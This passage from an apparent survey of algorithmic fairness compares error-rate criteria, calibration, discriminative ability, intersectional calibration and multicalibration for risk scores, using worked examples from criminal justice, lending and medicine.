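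In an invented case, a lender assigns high and low interest rates by coin toss. In each of two groups, 100 people get the low rate and 100 get the high rate. In the group with better credit, 10 people default at the low rate and 30 at the high rate. In the group with worse credit, 40 default at the low rate and 60 at the high rate. A system flags everyone with a high rate as a likely defaulter.

| | Better credit | Worse credit |
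|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 40% |

In the group with better credit, most defaulters had a high interest rate. In the other group, poor credit was often enough to cause a default even without a high rate. Interest rates and group membership are therefore related among borrowers who defaulted, although they are unrelated among all borrowers. The flag also fails predictive parity. Adding credit ratings would let the lender build a score that satisfies sufficiency, but it would not generally produce separation.

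Baer and colleagues do find separation useful when the features are effects of the outcome. Suppose an advertiser wants to show a programming job to programmers. Programmers of both sexes are equally likely to visit a site for programming questions, so a prediction that uses only those visits satisfies separation. A prediction that uses visits to Pinterest violates it, because in this example those visits reveal something about a user's sex but nothing more about programming. Separation therefore identifies the feature that seems fair to use, but only if the advertiser knows who is a programmer. If the recorded outcome is a click on the advertisement, separation fails again.

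Most risk scores use features that come before the outcome. The outcome depends partly on those features, which supply the signal, and partly on noise, so two people with the same outcome may have had quite different prospects beforehand. Baer and colleagues propose a modified class of criteria, called separation by signal, which compares people by the predictable part of the outcome. The running example satisfies these criteria if the signal is true risk and the scores equal it, because people with the same risk then have the same score in both groups.

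That brings the test close to the single threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel defend. The test also has the same weakness, since true risk depends on which features the developer recorded. For someone who thinks only actual conduct can justify jail, the diagrams show why error rates are unequal but don't make the inequality fair.

### What to believe and what to do

Hellman argues that predictive parity mainly concerns what officials should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what they do. What someone should do depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on what they believe. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has rabies after a bat gets into the house, and still recommend the vaccine, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that a man punched someone should acquit him of a crime but find him liable in a civil case, because a mistake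 has different consequences in the two trials.

Unequal accuracy can itself be unfair, but Hellman thinks the direction of the errors matters more. If an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, one would want to know whether the men's grades are too high or too low before deciding whether the exam wrongs them. Long's argument about hidden thresholds still applies, but on that argument calibration matters because it affects decisions, which is consistent with Hellman's main point.

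Hellman's own measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and she calls equality of this ratio error ratio parity. She illustrates it with invented parole results for two groups of 100 people:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 60 | 16 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 20 | 5 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 6 | 22 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 14 | 57 |
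| Positive predictive value | 75% | 76% |
| Negative predictive value | 70% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |
| Error ratio | 6.5 | 0.14 |

In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the risk labels are about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but the errors mostly harm Black defendants and favor white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but were labeled high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people who reoffended but were labeled low risk. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

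Hellman argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives matters because it can reflect how a society weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security searches many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts follow William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A state that weighed mistakes as airport security does for Black defendants, but as Blackstone did for white defendants, would be discriminating by race.

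Error ratio parity is weaker than equalized odds because it compares groups only by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. A system with overall error rates of 10 percent in one group and 40 percent in another passes if false positives and false negatives are equally common within each group.

Hellman also accepts that unequal ratios do not prove unequal standards. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court applying its usual standard of proof would produce a very different ratio than it does for real suspects. Because of this problem, a version of infra-marginality, she treats the ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not a definition of it.

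Hellman gives two reasons to investigate an unequal ratio. One is that the records may be biased. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by citing arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan suspected that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. The other reason applies even when the records are accurate. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them predicts better but harms them further because of a wrong that someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

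Hellman also considers Aziz Huq's argument for counting the costs and benefits to a minority as a whole, including its members who are victims of crime. She rejects it as an answer to unfairness between the people the algorithm scores. Suppose an exam wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades, which helps less skilled men who never took it by reducing competition for jobs. That benefit does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. Her reply does not settle whether a court should accept some unfairness to defendants to protect other people.

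### An incentive to predict well for every group

When Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, they made the practical argument that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the group whose outcomes the model predicts badly to the institution that uses the model. Calibration puts much less pressure on the institution to improve its predictions. A lender with no useful data about a group can give every member the group's base rate and still have a calibrated score.

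Suppose a lender assesses two groups of 600 people, E and F, and half of each group would default. Its model has false positive and false negative rates of 10 percent in Group E and 30 percent in Group F. Both kinds of error cost the lender the same amount. With no constraint, the lender makes 60 mistakes in Group E and 180 in Group F, for a total of 240. Under equalized odds, it cannot do better than error rates of 30 percent in both groups, which raises the total to 360.

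| | Mistakes now | Mistakes if Group F's data become as good as Group E's | Mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Equalized odds | 360 | 120 | 240 |

Requiring equal error rates doubles what the lender gains from better data on Group F. The lender would gain nothing from better data on Group E until the model also improved for Group F.

The incentive works only if better data exist and cost less than the mistakes they would prevent. Until the lender gets better data, the constraint adds 120 mistakes in Group E without preventing any in Group F.

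Hellman's approach avoids those extra mistakes. She treats an unequal error ratio as a reason to spend money on better data, and does not require equal rates immediately. She also suggests letting a model use race to decide how much weight to give other features. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, and a model that ignores race would have to give it the same weight for both.

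### What a gap in error rates is evidence of

Fleisher takes the idea of a warning sign further and argues that every statistical fairness criterion is only evidence of whether a system is fair. Fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of murder, although a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's weapon can be stolen. Similarly, a good test can flag a fair system or miss an unfair one.

Counterexamples to both families of criteria support this view. Suppose a city assigns the maximum lead-paint risk score to every house because poisoning is terrible and removal is cheap. The score violates sufficiency if Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Fleisher also reports the philosopher Clinton Castro's example of a court that offers free anger management counselling to defendants with a high risk of violence. Men have a higher false positive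 rate because more of them are violent, but a man who gets counselling he did not need has little to complain about. The same gap would look much worse if the court jailed these men.

Whether unequal error rates are strong evidence of unfairness depends on what an auditor would expect from a fair system. For the credit score that consumers use themselves, Fleisher expects calibration. If repayment rates differ between groups, a calibrated score can be expected to have unequal error rates, so they are not evidence of unfairness. For pretrial detention, Fleisher expects a just system to have roughly equal false positive rates, and treats the gap in COMPAS's rates as stronger evidence than the tool's near-calibration.

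The gap in COMPAS's error rates is only weak evidence that the tool itself treated race improperly, because the groups had different arrest rates. Fleisher's broader claim is more convincing in holding that the different arrest rates are themselves a sign of injustice, through biased policing, unequal economic opportunities or both. If so, the error gap is evidence about the society that produced the data, and replacing the algorithm would not remove the cause.

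An auditor can narrow down the explanation by looking for other signs:

| Possible source of the gap | What else the auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Biased records | Independent evidence shows a smaller difference in conduct than the records do |
| Different standards | People at the margin of a flag have different risks in different groups |
| Less informative features for one group | The score ranks that group's members less accurately |
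| Different base rates | The gap is close to what Chouldechova's equation predicts from the base rates |

A gap in error rates can have several causes at once. For PATTERN, differences in base rates explained only a small part of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white men, but the rest could come from differences in how risk is distributed within each group.

Equal error rates do not prove fairness either. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalized odds can miss unfairness when a protected characteristic affects people's qualifications. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee passes the test perfectly, but the test does not show that past discrimination is why so few of the women were qualified.

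Equalizing error rates does not necessarily fix the problem that unequal rates are evidence of. A court could equalize the false positive rates of COMPAS by raising white defendants' scores until the tool wrongly flagged the same proportion of them as of Black defendants. Fleisher calls this kind of adjustment "news management." More white defendants would go to jail for no good reason, and every Black defendant would keep the same score.

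## Comparing how well a calibrated score separates people in each group

Raising one group's scores until the error rates match gives officials no new information about anyone. A calibrated score can also contain very little information, because calibration doesn't require it to separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. How well a score separates them is called its discriminative ability, which doesn't refer to unfair discrimination.

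Two hypothetical groups, G and H, each have 600 people and a base rate of 0.5. In Group G, half the people score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In Group H, everyone scores 0.5. If the outcome occurs exactly as often as each score predicts, the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate, threshold 0.4 | 10% | 100% |
| False negative rate, threshold 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
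| False positive rate, threshold 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| False negative rate, threshold 0.6 | 10% | 100% |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. In Group G, there is an 81 percent chance that the first person scores 0.9 and the second 0.1, and an 18 percent chance that they tie, so the AUROC is 0.90. In Group H, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the score ranks people no better than chance.

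A court that detained everyone who scored above 0.4 would jail 30 people in Group G and 300 in Group H who did not have the outcome. If a health programme used the score to fill 300 places, all of them would go to Group G, although half of the people who needed one were in Group H. Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity would not reveal the problem, because two gaps between the groups cancel out. The average score of people with the outcome is 0.32 higher in Group G than in Group H, and the average score of people without it is 0.32 lower.

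### How a calibrated score comes to lack information

Group H could be a second Group G whose scores the developer has averaged together. Merging scores in this way, called coarsening, preserves calibration. Suppose $n_i$ people in a group have the calibrated score $s_i$. Then $n_is_i$ of them have the outcome. If the developer merges several scores and gives everyone the average,

$$\bar s=\frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i},$$

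the numerator is the number of people with the outcome and the denominator is the number of people, so the new score equals their outcome rate.

To keep a merged score calibrated in every group, the developer generally has to average the scores separately for each group. Merging the two scores in the running example gives 0.5 in Group 1 and 0.3 in Group 2, so a single merged score would be wrong for at least one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that sorting accurate risk estimates into categories with shared cutoffs can misalign groups by at most one step on the scale. This sorting alone therefore can't explain why women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower on COMPAS.

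Coarsening moves people's scores towards their group's average, and whether this helps or harms them depends on the threshold. A lender could use it to exclude a minority whose average applicant would not qualify. A court could use it to release every white defendant if they were low-risk on average.

Redlining is the best-known version of this. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is 20 percent or more. It has 500 applicants from the north of a city, where four in five are white, and 500 from the south, where four in five are Black. Income and credit history would show that each applicant has a risk of either 10 or 60 percent. The high-risk applicants make up 10 percent of applicants of each race in the north and 40 percent in the south. If the lender ignores this information and scores people by neighbourhood, everyone in the north gets a score of 15 percent and everyone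 in the south gets 30 percent. These scores are calibrated for both races, but the lender refuses every applicant from the south.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, neighbourhood only | 20% | 80% |
| Approved, income and credit history | 66% | 84% |
| AUROC, neighbourhood only | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, income and credit history | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The lender turns away 300 southern applicants with a 10 percent risk, 240 of them Black, and lends to 50 northern applicants with a 60 percent risk. It gives up profit to do so, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel call redlining taste-based discrimination.

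Comparing AUROCs between races would not expose this lender, because the neighbourhood score is almost equally poor for both. An auditor also has to compare the score with the best one that could be built from the available data.

The same thing can happen without any intent to discriminate. An inexperienced developer may leave out an important predictor. Others deliberately drop features that predict better in one group than in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that this seemingly fair choice can also produce the effects of redlining. Sometimes the information was never collected, as with borrowers whose credit reports list only one or two accounts.

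### Two requirements for a fair score

Petersen and colleagues argue that a fair risk score should be about equally informative for every group. They divide this into two requirements, similar calibration and similar discriminative ability. They assess the score itself, separately from any decision based on it.

A score can be well calibrated without separating people well, or the reverse. Group H's scores are perfectly calibrated but don't separate anyone. A score of 0.51 for everyone with the outcome and 0.49 for everyone without it separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the actual rates are 100 percent and zero. Recalibration that keeps people in the same order would correct those numbers without changing the AUROC. Mean squared error combines calibration and separation, so a gap in that error between groups does not show which of the two differs.

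A score can be calibrated and have the same AUROC in two groups but still violate equalized odds. Suppose that 400 people in Group J score 0.8 and 200 score 0.2, while 200 people in Group K score 0.8 and 400 score 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, the base rates are 0.6 in Group J and 0.4 in Group K, and the AUROC is 0.78 in both. But at a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 33 percent in Group J and 11 percent in Group K, and the false negative rate is 11 percent in Group J and 33 percent in Group K.

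This is possible because each AUROC compares people only with others in their own group. Average scores are higher in Group J than in Group K, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. Separation compares people with the same outcome across groups and requires their scores to have the same distribution. Petersen and colleagues reject separation as a requirement for risk scores because a score that equalled everyone's true risk could fail it.

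Their two requirements still don't guarantee each group a proportionate share of a scarce resource. If everyone who scores 0.8 gets a place in a programme, Group K gets 33 percent of the places, although it contains 40 percent of the people with the outcome. Petersen and colleagues suggest that officials who want proportionate shares could derive a separate ranking from the scores rather than change the scores, which could make them less accurate.

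They tested their approach on two datasets. One covered 4,652 young people in Catalonia who had taken part in an educational programme after a conviction. Of these, 34 percent reoffended within five years. The model used features such as age, criminal record and type of offence. The researchers held back a fifth of the records for testing, and on these the model had an AUROC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.05. They then examined 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 people in the test data, but the estimates for the smaller groups were too uncertain to compare.

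Finding no significant gap in such data is weak evidence that none exists. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, points out that an audit may find no gap because there is no disparity, because it looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small.

The second study used far more data, from a national registry covering more than 400,000 people. The model predicted a diagnosis of major depression from demographic facts such as age, income, education, and whether a person lived alone. Overall calibration was excellent, with an error below 0.01, but AUROCs ranged from about 0.6 to 0.75 among 886 groups with at least 2,000 people each in the test data. An auditor who checked only overall calibration would have missed these differences. People in groups with higher AUROCs tended to receive more extreme scores, so a programme that enrolled the highest scorers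 would have reached those groups first.

By design, half of the people in the registry sample had a diagnosis. A score of 0.5 in this study therefore does not mean a 50 percent risk in the general population, and a health service would have to recalibrate the score before using it.

### Measures and their traps

The AUROC is a natural starting point because it doesn't depend on calibration and depends little on the base rate. But it covers every threshold, including ones that no official would use. If a hospital treats only the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, two groups can have the same AUROC but very different error rates at the threshold the hospital uses. The auditor can then measure the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

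Rare outcomes are another trap. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a test flags 80 of them and 5 percent of everyone else. The AUROC is 0.88, but only 14 percent of flagged people have the disease. For rare outcomes, Petersen and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall-gain curve instead. Precision is another name for the positive predictive value, and recall is the true positive rate. Both tend to look better when the outcome is common, so the method rescales them using the base rate $p$:

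$$\text{precision gain}=\frac{\mathrm{PPV}-p}{(1-p)\,\mathrm{PPV}},\qquad \text{recall gain}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-p}{(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}}.$$

A precision gain of 0 means that flagged people have the outcome no more often than the whole group, and 1 means that all flagged people have it. This makes groups with different base rates easier to compare, but the gain can be high even when most flagged people don't have the outcome. The test in the example has a precision gain of 0.94 because 14 of every 100 people it flags have the outcome, compared with 1 in 100 in the whole group. The auditor should report the plain predictive value as well.

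The spread of the scores is a simpler measure. If a score is calibrated in a group with base rate $p$, then

$$E[R\mid Y=1]-E[R\mid Y=0]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The more a calibrated score varies, the further apart its averages are for people with and without the outcome. The gap between these averages is 0.64 in Group G and zero in Group H. This relationship does not hold for miscalibrated scores. If a developer gave people in Group H scores of 0.9 and 0.1 at random, the scores would vary as much as those in Group G but contain no information about the outcome.

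Some medical scores predict when something will happen, and patients may leave a study before it does. Researchers then often use the concordance index, the chance that the person who has the event earlier also has the higher score. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, divide this index by group. If $T$ is the time until the event, their measure is

$$\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}=P(R_i>R_j\mid T_i<T_j,\;A_i=a,\;A_j=b).$$

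When $a$ and $b$ are the same group, this is the usual index within that group. When they differ, it measures how often the model correctly ranks a member of group $a$ above a member of group $b$ who has the event later. The overall index is a weighted average of all these values. If members of one group rarely have the event before members of the other, those pairs get little weight, and the overall index can be high even if the model ranks them poorly.

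Wang and colleagues applied the measure to a standard model of stroke risk that they had trained on three long-running American studies, and to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, using the records of about 20,000 patients:

| | Within the first group | Within the second group | First group has the earlier event | Second group has the earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
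| Stroke model: Black, white | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| PREVENT: men, women | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

The stroke model ranked people about equally well within each race. But when it compared a white person with someone of another race and the white person had the earlier stroke, it ranked the white person as higher risk only 62 percent of the time. PREVENT ranked women against other women more accurately than it ranked men against other men. When it compared a woman with a man, though, it was somewhat less likely to rank the woman higher when she should have been than to rank the man higher when he should have been.

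Such a difference does not by itself show that a model is faulty. In the running example, where the score is perfectly calibrated, someone from Group 1 with the outcome ranks above someone from Group 2 without it 88 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Someone from Group 2 with the outcome ranks above someone from Group 1 without it only 62 percent of the time. The gap arises because high scores are more common in Group 1. Wang and colleagues describe their measure as a form of separation, which helps explain why it can conflict with calibration. They prefer separation for allocating scarce medical care, where a patient's place in the queue can matter more than the exact risk.

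Adding a constant to one group's scores raises one of the two cross-group values and lowers the other, without affecting the ranking within either group. In data on deaths among 7,874 Minnesota residents, a model that included sex had cross-group values of 0.80 and 0.43. Leaving out sex brought them to 0.64 and 0.63. The researchers also altered two blood measurements for all the women so that the measurements partly revealed sex. The values then moved apart again, to 0.77 and 0.46, although the model still left out sex. The values within each sex barely changed throughout.

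The measure also needs a correction for people who leave a study early. If 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another remain when an event occurs, only 40 percent of pairs with one person from each group are still observable, so each of those pairs counts 2.5 times. The correction works only if leaving is unrelated to risk within each group, so it fails if, for example, the sickest patients are the most likely to drop out.

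### Telling a poor model from a real difference

A gap in AUROC may also reflect a real difference in how risk is distributed. In the running example, the AUROC is 0.80 in Group 1 and 0.70 in Group 2, although each score means the same thing in both groups. If the scores equal people's true risks, no model that uses the same features can do better. This is another instance of infra-marginality. Hedden showed with the example of two rooms of people with coins that such a difference need not be unfair.

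In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) considered several ways in which groups can differ, including in their features, their base rates, and the relation between features and outcome. The best possible model did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these cases, even with unlimited representative data.

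This makes some worrying results hard to interpret. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.742 for adults under 40 and 0.607 for those aged 60 and over, the age group with the highest risk. The model is clearly less useful for choosing among older patients. But the lower AUROC may reflect less variation in risk among them, and the two figures do not show whether a better model could rank them more accurately.

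Pfohl and colleagues propose a partial check in which the auditor weights the whole population so that its scores match one group's distribution, then recalculates the AUROC. In the running example, matching Group 2 means giving people who score 0.8 a weight of 0.25 and people who score 0.2 a weight of 0.625. The weighted AUROC is 0.70, the same as in Group 2, so the mix of scores explains that group's lower AUROC.

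The check cannot show whether the scores are any good. If the auditor weights Groups G and H together to match Group H, only people who score 0.5 remain, and all of them are in Group H. The weighted population therefore has the same AUROC as Group H, 0.50. The mix of scores again appears to explain the whole difference in AUROC, even if the developer had thrown away information that could have separated those people. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A badly fitted model can also pass the version of the check that weights by features instead of scores.

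A more informative test is to improve the model and see whether the gap closes. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides prediction error into three parts, each with a different remedy. The model may be too simple to fit one group well, and a more flexible model or a separate one for that group should help. There may be too little training data, so more records should help. Or people with the same recorded features may have different outcomes, and only new features can reduce this part of the error. If this last part differs between groups, equalizing their errors requires either new information or predictions that are less accurate than they could be.

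The most thorough example is Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), which studied how well a widely used American credit score predicted default among mortgage applicants. The score's AUROC was 7 percent lower for racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. To include rejected applicants, the researchers measured default by missed payments on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

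To test whether the model caused the gap, they trained their own on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from credit reports. They also tried training a separate model for each group and giving the groups equal weight in training. Neither change meaningfully reduced the gap, so it was unlikely to come from designing the model mainly around the majority.

Blattner and Nelson then examined the credit reports. The score's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Minority applicants were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, and the score was less accurate for people with such a default. The researchers sorted applicants into nine types of credit file and estimated that group differences in the mix of types accounted for 46 to 53 percent of the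 gaps.

The rest came mainly from people who had never defaulted. Adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap, so poorer and minority borrowers' use of payday lenders, who often don't report to the main credit bureaus, does not seem to explain it. These borrowers may instead have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit report. The researchers found some evidence for this but could not confirm it.

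So part of the gap may be a real difference in predictability. The part that comes from thin credit files is partly due to lenders, because people they refuse have fewer chances to build a credit history. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the score equally precise for both groups reduced the disparity in approval rates by up to half.

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more optimistic about better models. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because it worked better with low-quality data. This doesn't necessarily contradict Blattner and Nelson, since a model that improves predictions for every group can still leave a gap between them.

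If new data close a gap, the old score was missing information that someone could have collected. If they don't, the difference may be real, or the auditor may have added the wrong data. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* tested adding records of the money going in and out of people's bank accounts. A machine-learning model that combined these records with credit reports was the most predictive of those tested, overall and in every subgroup. But adding bank records helped less than switching to machine learning, according to FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025). Limits in the data also made it hard to measure the effect on people with little or no credit history, who probably have the most to gain.

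## Finding differences that a calibrated score averages away

Bank records can help a lender tell apart borrowers who look the same on a credit report. Without such data, people with the same score may have very different risks, and a calibration test cannot detect this. Differences in risk due to factors the model leaves out are called unmodelled heterogeneity.

### Why outcomes alone cannot reveal the differences

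Suppose 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.5. They might all have a risk of 0.5, or 50 of them might have a risk of 0.2 and the other 50 a risk of 0.8. Either way, about 50 of the 100 will have the outcome.

An auditor might hope that outcomes would vary more in the mixed group, but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on how often it occurs. Let $r$ be a person's risk given more information than the score uses. Among people who score $s$,

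$$s(1-s)=E[r(1-r)]+\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The term $E[r(1-r)]$ is the uncertainty that would remain if officials knew everyone's risk, and $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ measures how much the risks differ. When everyone's risk is 0.5, the terms are 0.25 and 0. In the mixed group they are 0.16 and 0.09, which also add to 0.25. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. The terms are then 0 and 0.25, and a score of 0.5 for everyone is still calibrated.

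If the same 100 people could go through the follow-up period many times, the number of outcomes would vary less in the mixed group, with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 5. But each person goes through it only once, and a larger sample of people with the same score wouldn't reveal the difference. The auditor needs another feature, such as stable housing, that separates the people at 0.2 from the people at 0.8.

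Suppose a court detains everyone who scores 0.4 or more. In the mixed group, it detains 50 people whose risk is only 0.2, although by its own standard it should release them. The court can't detect this mistake from error rates either, because it can expect 50 false positives whether the risks are mixed or all equal. If it had a feature that separated the two halves, it would detain only the 50 high-risk people. False positives would fall from 50 to 10, though the court would also release 10 people who went on to reoffend.

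### Combinations of groups

Sometimes the missing feature is already in the records, and the auditor has simply not combined it with another. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, gives an example with seven people in which a score is calibrated by race and by sex but not for Black women. Multiplying the example by 100 gives these figures for people who score two thirds:

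| | People | With the outcome | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| White men | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Black women | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Two thirds of the Black people have the outcome, and so do two thirds of the white people, the men and the women. Yet the score is wrong for all four combinations of race and gender. It understates how likely Black women are to have the outcome, which helps them if the outcome is reoffending and harms them if it is being qualified for a job.

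Stewart connects this to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used when she introduced the term intersectionality. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. The court would not let five Black women sue on behalf of Black women specifically. They could allege race or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two, and the company's hiring of women before 1964 counted against a claim of sex discrimination.

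An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the combinations directly. If a score is calibrated for Black women and for Black men, it is also calibrated for Black people overall, because merging two groups with the same outcome rate leaves the rate unchanged. But even ten yes-or-no features divide a population into 1,024 groups, many of which may be too small to test.

### Which group determines what a score means

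Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the fact that everyone belongs to many groups to attack the main argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. In Hu's example, a score of 8 is supposed to indicate a risk of 80 percent. Eight equally large groups receive it, with these outcome rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
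| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80 percent, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. It is not calibrated by sex, because the rate is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, scores 8. Her estimated risk is 80 percent based on her race or age alone, 67.5 percent based on her sex alone, and 70 percent based on all three. Using more facts doesn't move the estimate steadily in one direction. It falls from 67.5 percent for women to 65 percent for white women, then rises to 70 percent for 20-year-old white women.

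A person belongs to many groups with different outcome rates, and it is unclear which rate, if any, is that person's own probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that writers such as Hedden and Long assume an answer without defending it. If calibration by race determined what each score meant, race would have to be the right reference class for everyone, and learning someone's age or sex should not change anyone's estimate of their risk.

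According to Hu, if we could identify the right group for each person, we wouldn't need calibration to reassure us, because we could look up that group's outcome rate. If we couldn't identify the right groups, we wouldn't know whether the score was calibrated for them.

A defender could still claim that scores mean the same thing for women and men on average. Hu replies that this is little comfort to a particular woman, because courts make decisions about individuals. Hedden claims that miscalibration treats people differently because of their group. Hu answers that we cannot tell from the statistics which of Emily's groups was the reason for her score, since the algorithm combines many features and doesn't first classify her as a woman.

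Hu allows that calibration may be justified in some other way, including as a diagnostic tool. The argument is also consistent with a weaker version of the usual claim. If a judge knows only a defendant's score and race, and the score is calibrated by race, then race gives the judge no reason to change the estimate. This claim is about the judge's evidence, not the defendant's own probability, and it may stop being true when the judge learns something else.

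Requiring calibration for every possible group would be unrealistic, because each person is also a group of one. That person either has the outcome or does not, so their score would have to be 1 or 0. Stewart shows that allowing a small error barely helps. If scores may be off by at most 5 percentage points in any group, each person's score must be within 5 points of their actual outcome.

### Multicalibration

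Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between testing a few large groups and testing every possible group. The auditor chooses a large collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups that may overlap, and requires approximate calibration in all of them. For every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every score $v$,

$$\bigl|P(Y=1\mid R=v,\,S)-v\bigr|\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The full definition exempts up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some scores may apply to too few people to check.

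A simple rule can define the collection of groups, such as every combination of up to four recorded features. The groups need not be based on race, sex or any other protected characteristic. For example, if one of these combinations identifies the reliable borrowers in a poor community, their scores must be accurate too.

The algorithm can start from an existing model or give everyone a score of 0.5. It then repeats these steps:

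1. Sort the current scores into narrow bins.
2. In each group and bin, compare the average score with the outcome rate, ignoring cells with too few people.
3. If the gap in a cell exceeds the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that cell, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
4. Sort the new scores into bins and check again, because a correction for one group may have disturbed another.
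5. Stop when no cell has a gap above the tolerance.

The process has to end because each correction makes the scores more accurate. If a cell contains a share $w$ of the population and its average score is wrong by $\Delta$, correcting that error lowers the mean squared error by $w\Delta^2$. This cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections are possible.

Hu's example shows how the corrections interact. Suppose the auditor knows the outcome rates exactly, lists only race, age and sex as groups, and corrects for sex, then race, then age.

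| | Emily's group (white women, 20) | Black women, 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| After correcting by sex | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| After correcting by race | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| After correcting by age | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Actual outcome rate | 0.700 | 0.800 |

The scores end up correct for all eight combinations, although the auditor listed none of them. After the correction for sex, only women score 0.675, so correcting the scores of white people at 0.675 changes only white women's scores. But if the auditor tolerates gaps of up to 5 points, the algorithm stops after the correction for sex, because every listed group is then within 2.5 points. This would leave the score for 35-year-old Black women 12.5 points too low.

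Real auditors have to estimate the outcome rates from a sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a sample is large enough if its size is of the order of

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups costs little data. Ten yes-or-no features define 59,049 groups if each feature may be present, absent or ignored, and covering all of them takes only about five times as much data as covering eight groups. Greater precision is much more expensive. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 45, and reducing the smallest group from 10 to 1 percent of the population multiplies it by 32. These figures describe what is enough to guarantee success, so a real dataset may need less.

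The sample has to be this large partly because each correction determines which cells the algorithm checks next. If it kept checking the same records, it could fit chance patterns in them. The researchers limit this with methods from differential privacy, which restrict how much any one person's record can affect the results. The basic algorithm is also slow because it checks every group in turn. Faster searches exist for some kinds of collections of groups, but the researchers proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no method can be fast for all of them.

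The corrected model is also more cumbersome to use. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing the corrections as a list and applying them one at a time to each new prediction.

### When the extra step is worth it

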